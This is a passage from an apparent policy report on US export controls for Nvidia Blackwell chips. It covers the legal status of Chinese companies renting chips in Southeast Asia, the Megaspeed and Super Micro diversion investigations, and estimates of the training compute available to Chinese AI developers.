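| A neocloud with no Chinese parent buys chips and rents them to a Chinese company | Generally no, unless it knew of a prohibited military or weapons use |
| The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company buys chips | Yes, according to BIS |
| A local telecom company buys servers for one Chinese tenant | Disputed |

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud with no Chinese owners buys 1,000 B200s for its data centre in Johor and later rents half of them to a company in Shanghai. Malaysia was not among the countries for which BIS was enforcing a general licence requirement, so the neocloud could import the chips without a licence. Renting them out did not transfer them, because the tenant used them remotely and the neocloud kept control. This is the arrangement that the 2009 and 2014 opinions support most clearly.

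The neocloud had to break off the deal only if it knew of a prohibited use, not just because it knew the tenant was Chinese. It could not protect itself by ignoring plain signs that a tenant worked for military intelligence, but the EAR did not require it to examine every model its tenants trained.

A landlord that provides only space and power is in a different position, because it doesn't own the servers in its building. In *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), Greenberg Traurig warns that such landlords may have wrongly assumed that export controls did not concern them, and that even operators outside the United States could be liable for restricted chips that a tenant or subtenant brings in. A Johor landlord could therefore be liable if a Chinese subsidiary installed its own Blackwell servers without a licence, even though it could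 lawfully have housed a neocloud that rented chips to the subsidiary's parent.

Suppose the Shanghai company owns a subsidiary in Singapore, which buys the 1,000 chips and installs them in Johor. On BIS's reading, this purchase needed a licence from the day Blackwell chips went on sale, even if the subsidiary wanted them for ordinary commercial work.

A seller might argue that it did not know who owned the buyer. That argument was probably stronger before the Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test from section 744.23 to section 742.6. Licence requirements in section 744.23 generally depend on what the exporter knows, while those in section 742.6 depend on the item and its destination, usually without any condition about knowledge. Some sellers nevertheless treated the rule's suspension as permission. Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace each customer's ownership to the people who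 ultimately benefit from it.

Ownership can be hard to classify. A start-up that has no parent company and moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore may fall outside the headquarters test if the move is real. A company whose shares are divided among several Chinese groups may have no single "ultimate parent".

Another BIS rule, issued in September 2025, extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and certain other lists to firms at least half owned by one or more listed companies. For example, if two listed Chinese companies each held 30 per cent of a Singaporean buyer, the buyer faced the same restrictions as its owners. BIS suspended this rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), as part of the trade truce with China. The suspension did not affect the headquarters test, so a subsidiary with a Chinese ultimate parent still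 needed a licence for Blackwell chips.

In the third arrangement, a local telecom company with no Chinese parent buys the servers because a Chinese customer has agreed to rent all of them. INF Tech's reported use of Indosat's servers in Jakarta resembled this, and Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers considered it legal.

BIS's guidance words the licence requirement inconsistently. It first says that sellers need a licence to export advanced chips "to" companies headquartered in China, but when it explains the legal provision, it says that the requirement applies when the chips are "for" such companies. The telecom company is the buyer, so the sale is plainly not "to" the Chinese tenant, but it could be argued that the telecom company bought the servers "for" the tenant.

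The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the exported item. This definition also leaves unclear whether the telecom company or the tenant is the end user. The telecom company receives the servers and uses them to run a cloud business, while the tenant uses their computing power without receiving them.

The case for a broad reading is that a narrow one makes the headquarters test easy to avoid. A Chinese company that could not buy 2,000 chips through its subsidiary could choose the chip model, agree to rent every chip for five years and have a local company sign the purchase order. It could then use the chips just as if its subsidiary had bought them.

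The 2009 and 2014 opinions support a narrow reading. If using a chip remotely is not receiving it, buying a chip for someone else to use remotely should not count as delivering it to that person. The November 2026 rule also gives this argument some support, because it requires a licence only when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 333 B200s. If "for" already covered tenants, an exporter would have needed a licence to supply even one B200 for a Chinese tenant, and the new rule's threshold would have little purpose for such deals. BIS could answer that the new rule mainly covers data centres that buy chips for general use and rent some of them to Chinese customers.

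A judge or a BIS official would probably consider the facts of each deal. The telecom company would have a strong case if it had ordered the servers before it found the tenant, ran them with its own staff and could rent them to someone else. Its case would be weak if the tenant had paid for the servers, controlled who entered the room and could take the servers away when the contract ended. The rental would then look like a sale, and the telecom company might have transferred the chips to a Chinese company inside Indonesia. The long contracts common in the region fall between these extremes and leave room for disagreement.

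ByteDance's plan with Aolani Cloud would have raised similar questions on a much larger scale. Nvidia had no objection to the plan. It knows its products and customers well, but it also had a commercial interest in whether the plan was lawful.

### What BIS said in November 2026 about earlier deployments

BIS introduced the remote-access rule in November 2026 as an extension of controls that already existed. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) said that a licence was "at present" necessary to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips *for* companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. If "for" is read broadly, BIS was saying that some earlier deployments for Chinese tenants had needed licences.

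Morrison Foerster says that the rule makes "a series of significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. It also says that, since May 2025, it has been unclear which of the Diffusion Rule provisions that codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance remained valid. This uncertainty affects claims about past rentals and purchases, because a company needed to know which text was in force when its chips arrived.

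A company contesting BIS's assertions could also cite the agency's statements and conduct. BIS had twice advised that supplying computing power was not an export. In 2023 it asked for comments on cloud services without restricting them, and in May 2025 it tied its warning about AI training to military and weapons uses. In November 2026 it described its restrictions on data centres as "new". Wiley writes that even the November rule does not, on its face, entirely overturn BIS's earlier position on remote access, although it narrows that position considerably. The rule controls the chips that go into a data centre and does not treat every remote login as an export.

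The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has arguments on its side. BIS never said in its advisory opinions that a company could buy hardware on behalf of a buyer that needed a licence. It also said in its press release that the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to circumvent existing restrictions. But "circumvent" can describe a lawful way around a rule as well as a breach of it, so the press release does not prove that the earlier rentals were illegal.

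BIS's treatment of existing rentals does not settle whether they were lawful either. It gave data centres already providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence if they wanted to continue, or "face future export restrictions". A grace period makes most sense for services that were lawful when they began, but an agency can also give one to companies it believes broke the law if it cares more about compliance than punishment.

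If the rentals or purchases were unlawful, BIS could impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of each transaction, and for many violations it would not have to prove that the company meant to break the law. If a Singapore subsidiary had bought $20 million worth of Blackwell servers without a licence, the maximum would be $40 million. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove that the violation was wilful, which would be difficult if the seller had honestly misread the Diffusion Rule. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case, so it could still penalise a company in late 2030 for a sale made in late 2025.

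## Whether chips sent to the region were diverted to China

The case for letting Chinese companies rent Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia depends on the chips staying there. If someone moves the servers from a data centre in Johor to Shenzhen, the provider can no longer cut off the user and BIS can no longer easily inspect the servers.

One man has pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China, and prosecutors have charged three others in the same case. But no court has found that any particular batch of Blackwells went from Southeast Asia to China. Much of the suspicion concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean neocloud whose main customer was Alibaba. Megaspeed bought more Nvidia chips than any other company in Southeast Asia, and investigators in the United States and Singapore have been trying to establish what happened to the chips.

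### Megaspeed's origins

Megaspeed was once part of 7Road Holdings, a Chinese gaming company. Company filings summarised in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) show that it began in 2015 as 7Road International and became Megaspeed International in March 2023, five months after the United States first restricted AI chips. According to Thairath, 7Road sold the company to a British Virgin Islands firm controlled by Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Alice Huang.

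In November 2023 Huang's firm sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, a shell company in Singapore that was weeks old. Tan Yong Peng, a Singaporean, became a director of both companies and later Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days after the sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

The headquarters test took effect in the same month. If Megaspeed had still belonged to 7Road, it would have needed a U.S. licence for every advanced chip it bought from then on. A Singaporean parent removed that requirement, as long as the parent was not a front for someone in China. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and that its owners and operations are all outside China.

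A seller who relied on the filings would have misjudged who ran Megaspeed. The filings show Alice Huang leaving as managing director in November 2023 after eight months. But The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that she was chief executive when American agents interviewed her in June 2025. Singapore's government has since described her as one of the company's key controllers. Having a Chinese controller does not by itself make Megaspeed Chinese under the headquarters test.

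Megaspeed's accounts also don't show how it financed its equipment. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. AsiaOne reports that during 2024 its assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, but its cash-flow statement shows less than $1 million spent on investment that year. Someone else must have paid for most of the equipment, or Megaspeed must have received it on credit. Neoclouds often get credit from suppliers or advance payments from tenants, so this is not suspicious in itself. But Megaspeed did not explain where the money came from, and U.S. prosecutors have alleged that a Chinese businessman financed some of its servers.

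### 136,000 chips

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed bought much of its hardware through Aivres, the California server maker that also supplied the racks INF Tech used in Jakarta. Bloomberg analyzed Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and reported two months later that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half, or at least 68,000, were Blackwells, nearly twice as many as ByteDance planned to use in its deal with Aolani Cloud.

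Thairath reports that Bloomberg then compared the imports with Megaspeed's data centres and found that they did not match. Nvidia employees who visited the sites reportedly saw a few thousand Blackwell chips. Five thousand, for example, would be about 7 per cent of the Blackwells in the customs records. Bloomberg did not find clear evidence that the rest had gone to China.

There are several innocent explanations for a gap like this:

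- **The chips were in other buildings.** Megaspeed has data centres in both Malaysia and Indonesia, and the visitors may not have seen all of them.
- **The chips were still in storage.** By Nvidia's specifications, 68,000 Blackwells in B200 servers could draw about 122 megawatts, before the power for cooling. Data centres often wait months for that much electricity, and servers can arrive before it does.
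- **Megaspeed had passed them on lawfully.** It could have sold servers to another company in Malaysia, for instance, and the import records would still show Megaspeed as the importer.
- **The records overstated the number of chips.** Servers that enter Indonesia and later move to Malaysia can appear twice, as can machines that leave for repair and come back.

Double counting could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain nine-tenths of it. Storage could explain more, especially if the visits took place soon after the servers arrived. But at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 60,000 idle chips would cost their owner more than $4 million a day in lost income. Few companies can afford that for long, and Megaspeed had very little cash.

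Each explanation should also be supported by records, such as warehouse receipts, a buyer's invoice or a running data centre's electricity bills. An inspector can also compare each server's serial number with the manufacturer's list. Megaspeed has not published such a comparison, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether some of the chips did leave the region.

### Inspections and denials

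Megaspeed responded to Bloomberg on 23 December 2025, saying that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites several times over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). It called Bloomberg's article misleading and threatened to sue. Nvidia supported its customer, saying that it had accounted for all the chips. In November 2026 Nvidia still said that the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

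The U.S. government's account makes these denials less convincing. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments took the unusual step of describing an open investigation. The Straits Times gives their chronology:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and began investigating Megaspeed.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
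- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed for an end-use check, an inspection to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

BIS therefore did not clear Megaspeed after the June visit, although the company's statement implied that it had. Inspectors may find nothing wrong because they did not see everything. The two departments described a visit to Megaspeed in Singapore, but most of the chips were supposed to be in Malaysia and Indonesia.

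Nvidia vouched for Megaspeed in December 2025, six months after it had stopped selling to the company. Its public statements that winter did not indicate that Megaspeed was on its no-sell list. Nvidia could still have been sincere, since a cautious company might drop a customer under investigation without believing the accusations.

The list also weakens one innocent explanation, that some of the chips had not yet been installed. If Nvidia's partners stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, most of the imported chips should have arrived by late summer, leaving time to install many of them before Bloomberg's report in December.

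### Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry says no foreign government had asked for the investigation.

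In November 2026 the ministry announced that the police had found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over those declarations. The police still warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

This finding clears Huang of less than it might seem to. Whether or not the police can prove that she was responsible for a false declaration, the servers could have gone to China or stayed in Johor.

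On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed said it was examining its own chip export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that outside lawyers are leading the inquiry. On 15 November, the company said that Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and that its business was legitimate and lawful. The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist that month anyway. BIS can do this if it has reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens American interests, a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

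### Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia's statements matter in this case because the company has inspected Megaspeed's data centres and has the sales records.

The main concern about the chip sales is whether the relationship led Nvidia to supply Megaspeed more readily or check it less carefully. No public evidence shows that it did. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law. Nvidia says it has no reason to believe that anyone compromised its secrets or national security. Some American officials suspected Alice Huang of passing information to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Even if she did, investigators could not determine from that where the servers are.

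The affair gives outsiders a reason to want someone other than Nvidia to count the chips. Huang seems to have moved away from the claim that the matter was closed. In early December he told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence of diversion but would "get to the bottom" of it. The lawmakers are also examining how officials handled Megaspeed.

### The Super Micro prosecution

The strongest evidence of diversion comes from a case against people who worked for or with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, another official; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they conspired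 to send billions of dollars' worth of servers to China.

The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the user of servers meant for customers in China. When inspectors came, the conspirators allegedly showed them non-working replicas because the real machines were already gone. If this is true, the inspectors would not have discovered the diversion by visiting the building unless they had checked that the servers worked.

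The charges concern about $2.5 billion worth of servers. That sum would buy about 36,000 chips at $69,000 each, the approximate hardware cost per chip in the Aolani plan, or about 74,000 at $34,000 each, the average value in Megaspeed's import records. Some of the servers may have held older chips, so these figures are not estimates of diverted Blackwells. They do suggest that the alleged scheme was about as large as the biggest rentals from named local providers for which the press has reported a size.

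Sun changed his plea to guilty in October on four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Of the evidence in these cases, Sun's plea comes closest to proof. It establishes his guilt, but a jury must still decide whether Liaw took part, and the plea does not settle how many servers reached China or which chips they contained.

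### The December 2026 indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors replaced the March charges with a broader indictment and linked the case to Megaspeed for the first time. The new defendant is Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who owns several companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the defendants diverted servers to China for customers including Megaspeed and its clients.

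Shao allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed, helped arrange their shipment to China, and used his companies to hide who the orders were for. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that one alleged recipient was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison.

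Inquisitr gives the fullest account of the alleged dealings between Shao and Liaw. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reproduces a photograph from the indictment that shows them visiting a server maker's office in California around January 2025, so they evidently knew each other before the orders. In late February the server maker put Megaspeed on hold because of compliance concerns, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the server maker's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

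At eight GPUs per server, that order was for more than 8,000 chips. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly and gain an early share of the market. The wording suggests a new product, possibly a later Blackwell model.

If the messages are genuine, they show that Liaw knew Megaspeed was behind orders in other companies' names. But Megaspeed was a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia, so a secret sale to Megaspeed was not necessarily a sale to China. To prove diversion to China, the prosecutors need evidence of where the servers went, or at least of where the defendants had agreed to send them. They don't have to trace every machine, because the charges are for conspiracy.

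The defendants and companies have answered as follows:

- Liaw, who is 71 and an American citizen, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial.
- Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, and Shao are fugitives, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao is believed to be in China, and the Associated Press could not establish whether he had a lawyer.
- Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in March that it was cooperating with the government and that the defendants' alleged conduct was against its policies.
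- Megaspeed distanced itself from Shao the day after the announcement, as reported in ABC News' *Megaspeed distances itself from Chinese CEO accused in scheme* (2026).

The indictment does not charge Alice Huang. It mentions an "Owner-1" who appears to be her, the Associated Press reported. Because Shao is unlikely to leave China to stand trial, a jury will probably hear the allegations about Megaspeed only if prosecutors present them at Liaw's trial.

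Even a conviction might not show whether the 136,000 chips were diverted. Megaspeed imported those chips into Malaysia and Indonesia in its own name, many of them through Aivres, while the indictment concerns Super Micro servers that other companies ordered on Megaspeed's behalf. The indictment could be true even if all the imported chips are where they should be. Nvidia's inspections do not refute the new charges either, because servers bought in another company's name and sent straight to China would never have been in Megaspeed's buildings.

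### "Company-1" and Alibaba

The March indictment did not name the Southeast Asian buyer that allegedly posed as the user of the servers, calling it only "Company-1". In Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), people familiar with the matter said the company was based in Bangkok and played a key part in Thailand's national AI programme. They also said Alibaba was suspected of being one of several end customers in China.

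These are anonymous accounts of what officials suspect, and Alibaba is not a defendant. Alibaba's use of Megaspeed's data centres does not confirm the suspicion, because Alibaba could have rented chips lawfully in Malaysia without receiving any smuggled servers in China. The unnamed conglomerate in the December indictment could also be a different company.

If Bloomberg is right about Company-1, the case also shows why American officials worry about more than small trading firms with rented offices. A company helping to build a national AI programme has a believable reason to order thousands of servers, so the seller would have had to check whether it had enough space, electricity and customers for them all.

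In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice accused three people of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and ship them to China by a similar route, through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one person from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, in August 2026 over exports of AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

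### Singapore's server-fraud case

Singapore brought its first prosecution a year before the Super Micro indictment. On 27 February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Prosecutors later said the transactions were worth about $390 million.

K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that the servers came from Dell and Super Micro and probably contained Nvidia chips. Companies in Singapore had bought the servers and sent them to Malaysia. He did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

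Prosecutors later charged a fourth person in the case, and on 13 November 2026 they charged a fifth, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies in which he was a key officer. The new charges are for money laundering, according to Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual And Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026). AsiaOne describes the prosecution as unrelated to Megaspeed, which the police were investigating at the same time as the original three men.

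In 2025, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA linked the case to chips for DeepSeek, but the defendants are charged with lying to the supplier, so prosecutors could win without showing that any servers reached China. The case is also weak evidence about Blackwells, because the alleged lies date from 2023 and 2024, mostly before Nvidia was shipping Blackwells in large numbers.

### The claims about DeepSeek

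In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, had entered China in three months, citing sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. The Blackwell B200 was the most sought-after. Dealers told the newspaper that Chinese buyers obtained chips in Southeast Asia, among other places. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it services and supports only authorised products.

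In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Its unnamed sources said the chips went to data centres in countries where Nvidia may sell them before smugglers moved them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of sham data centres of this kind and called the idea "farfetched", but said it would pursue any tip. DeepSeek did not comment.

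A senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, as the official claimed, somebody almost certainly sent them there unlawfully. Proof that DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwells would not by itself show diversion, because the company could generally have rented them lawfully in Malaysia at the time.

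The two reports partly support each other, but they may not be independent, because the official and The Information's sources could have relied on the same intelligence or rumours. Neither report included documents, photographs or serial numbers that an outsider could check. Only The Information described a route through third countries, and the official's account would also fit chips that reached China by another route.

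### How strong the evidence is in each case

The cases are often reported together as one story of smuggling through Southeast Asia, but they have reached very different stages.

| Case | Admitted or officially found | Charged | Reported or suspected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips | Singapore police warned Alice Huang about inaccurate information, but found insufficient evidence of false-declaration offences | Nobody | Far fewer Blackwells on site than in import records | Megaspeed and Nvidia say they know of no evidence of diversion |
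| Super Micro servers | Sun pleaded guilty to conspiracy | Liaw, Chang and Shao | Company-1 is in Bangkok; Alibaba was one end customer | Liaw pleaded not guilty; Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its policies; Megaspeed distances itself from Shao |
| Singapore server fraud | No conviction reported | Five people, and companies | Some chips were for DeepSeek | Singapore's minister said in 2025 that the final destination was unknown |
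| DeepSeek's Blackwells | Nothing | Nobody | Several thousand smuggled chips; a data centre in Inner Mongolia | Nvidia called the smuggling account "farfetched"; DeepSeek has not commented |

The first two rows, Super Micro and Megaspeed, matter most to the argument about rental. In the Super Micro case, the alleged buyers never intended to run a data centre with the servers they diverted. That is a reason to check buyers more carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether chips leave data centres that have real tenants. If Megaspeed's missing Blackwells turned out to be in China, that would weaken the case for rental much more, because Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner with working data centres and a large paying customer.

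## What the computing contributed to Chinese models and to the Chinese military

According to press reports, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their leading AI models in Southeast Asia. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia could support a training run far larger than those in published estimates for recent Chinese models. It is hard to say how much weaker Chinese models would be without the rented chips, because developers also had Nvidia chips inside China and found ways to train with less computing. No public source ties rented Blackwell chips to specific military work.

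### Which models Chinese companies trained abroad

Alibaba's main language models are the Qwen family, and ByteDance's are Doubao. A data-centre operator in Singapore told the Financial Times why the companies train these models in Southeast Asia: "You need the best chips to train the most cutting-edge models." The Irish Times also published the November 2025 article, as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond. The article does not identify a model version or a type of chip, so it is good evidence that the companies train models abroad but weak evidence that they use Blackwell chips.

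Developers' technical reports are seldom useful for identifying the chips a model was trained on, because few developers disclose their training hardware. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, found this when it examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site in 2026.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information from the models. Before training, a program fills a model with random numbers, and the order in which a GPU generates them depends on how many processor cores it has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* described a search for the combinations of chip and starting settings that would reproduce these traces. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed it.

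Six recent models from four Chinese developers matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, Nvidia's previous chip generation. One of the six, Kimi K3.1-Pro, may be a later version of Kimi K3.

| Developer | Earlier model matching Hopper | First full models matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash and V4-Pro, April 2026 |
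| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7, April 2026 | MiniMax-M3, June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 |

A match shows which kind of chip generated the starting numbers. The developer probably used the same kind for the training that followed, but the match does not prove this or show which country the chip was in.

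Qwen is missing from the table. The newest Qwen models that Unemployment Labs could read match Hopper chips, as do Tencent's. This is consistent with the Financial Times's reporting, because Alibaba could have rented H100s or H200s, which are Hopper chips, in Malaysia, or used Blackwells for models it has not published. ByteDance generally keeps its leading Doubao models private, so this method cannot test them. Alibaba and ByteDance have the best-documented rentals in the region, but other companies' use of Blackwell is better documented.

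### Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the only one of the six models that a named official has linked to Southeast Asia. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released it in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is among the largest models from any Chinese developer. A few days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300 is a later Blackwell product. Schwartz reported for The Information that Moonshot did not respond and that BIS confirmed it was investigating whether Chinese companies like Moonshot were using advanced American chips.

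In another report, The Information said the training took place inside China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, people with knowledge of the matter said Moonshot had used Blackwells belonging to two Chinese companies. Neither company had enough, so Moonshot had to connect eight-chip servers across several data centres.

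K3's fingerprint fits Kratsios's account slightly better because it matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72. The chips in eight-chip servers have a different number of cores. But Moonshot could have generated K3's starting numbers on one machine and trained the model on others.

The argument about rental depends heavily on where Moonshot trained K3, one of China's strongest models. A ban on remote access could have stopped or delayed K3 if Moonshot trained it in Thailand, but would have made no difference if Moonshot trained it in China on smuggled chips.

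A later contract suggests what Blackwell computing costs inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing papers, which Bloomberg had seen, for an August 2026 deal in which Moonshot rents 32 servers, or 256 chips, in the western city of Qingyang for $64.8 million. Bloomberg estimated that this was about four and a half times the American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. The deal came too late to have helped train K3. But if the price is genuine, a Chinese developer that can rent in Malaysia at ordinary rates saves a great deal of money and doesn't have to assemble a cluster from scattered lots.

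### Training, foreign users and Chinese users

Chinese companies use data centres in Southeast Asia to serve foreign customers as well as to train models. Alibaba and ByteDance sell cloud services abroad, and a user in Jakarta gets a faster response from Johor than from Beijing. ByteDance wanted its planned Malaysian cluster partly to serve foreign customers, so only some of those chips would have been available for training.

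Serving users in China is different because of Chinese data rules. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company can send personal data abroad only if it meets certain conditions, which for large amounts include a government security assessment. Industry insiders described a stricter rule to the Financial Times, saying that Chinese technology companies may not take private data out of the country. A chatbot with millions of Chinese users would constantly send personal data across the border if it ran abroad, so its owner has good reason to run it in China.

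The same rules can lead a company to split the training of a single model between two countries. Suppose a Chinese hospital wants a model adapted to its patient records. Alibaba could train a general model on public text in Johor, copy it to China and finish the training there on the records. The first stage takes far more computing and uses less sensitive data, so it is easier to move abroad.

Chinese companies are increasingly using domestic chips for inference, the work of answering users, The Irish Times reports. Moonshot reportedly serves K3 on Nvidia's weaker H20 chips and recommends at least 64 of them for one installation. It soon ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list. Rented chips abroad can't easily take over this work, but a company that moves its training to Malaysia has more chips at home for its Chinese users.

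Start-ups may also use foreign data centres through a larger Chinese company. Many rent computing from Alibaba or ByteDance, according to Epoch AI. Two people told The New York Times that both Alibaba and its customers could use the chips at Megaspeed's sites. A small developer could therefore have trained a model in Johor without signing a contract there.

### What 36,000 chips could do in 90 days

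ByteDance's plan with Aolani Cloud shows how much training the largest rentals could support. The calculation below assumes that the 36,000 chips are B200s and that they run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed on average.

1. One B200 performs 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 36,000 of them perform 8.1 × 10^19 at their peak.
2. At 40 per cent utilisation, they perform 3.24 × 10^19 operations per second.
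3. Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds.
4. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

To compare this with the computing used to train a finished model, researchers multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens it was trained on, and then by six. They multiply by six because each parameter takes about two operations to process a token and four more to learn from it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

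Unemployment Labs estimates that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, with an uncertainty range of 1,000 to 8,000, for two to three months at 35 per cent utilisation. That implies roughly 1.3 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. By comparison, Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025.

| Training run | Approximate operations |
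|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 36,000 B200s for 90 days | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |

In 90 days, the full Malaysian cluster could thus have done about 19 times as much computing as was used to train K3, but only half as much as was used to train Grok 4. Newer American models may have used considerably more than Grok 4. Longterm Wiki lists an old Epoch AI projection that ten or more models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026.

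The smaller rentals look more important beside Chinese training runs than beside American ones. A Chinese developer does not need one of the region's giant clusters to train a model that competes with the best in China. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, slightly more than the estimate for K3. Even the $100 million worth of hardware that Aolani was operating in March 2026 could have come close to that estimate, if it consisted of Blackwells.

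None of these companies would have used all its computing on one final training run. Developers also test many smaller models, discard failed runs and generate training data, and an estimate of the computing used to train the finished model does not include this work.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading proprietary models because it was trained with less computing, and that the company planned to use more. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of the team's computing, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

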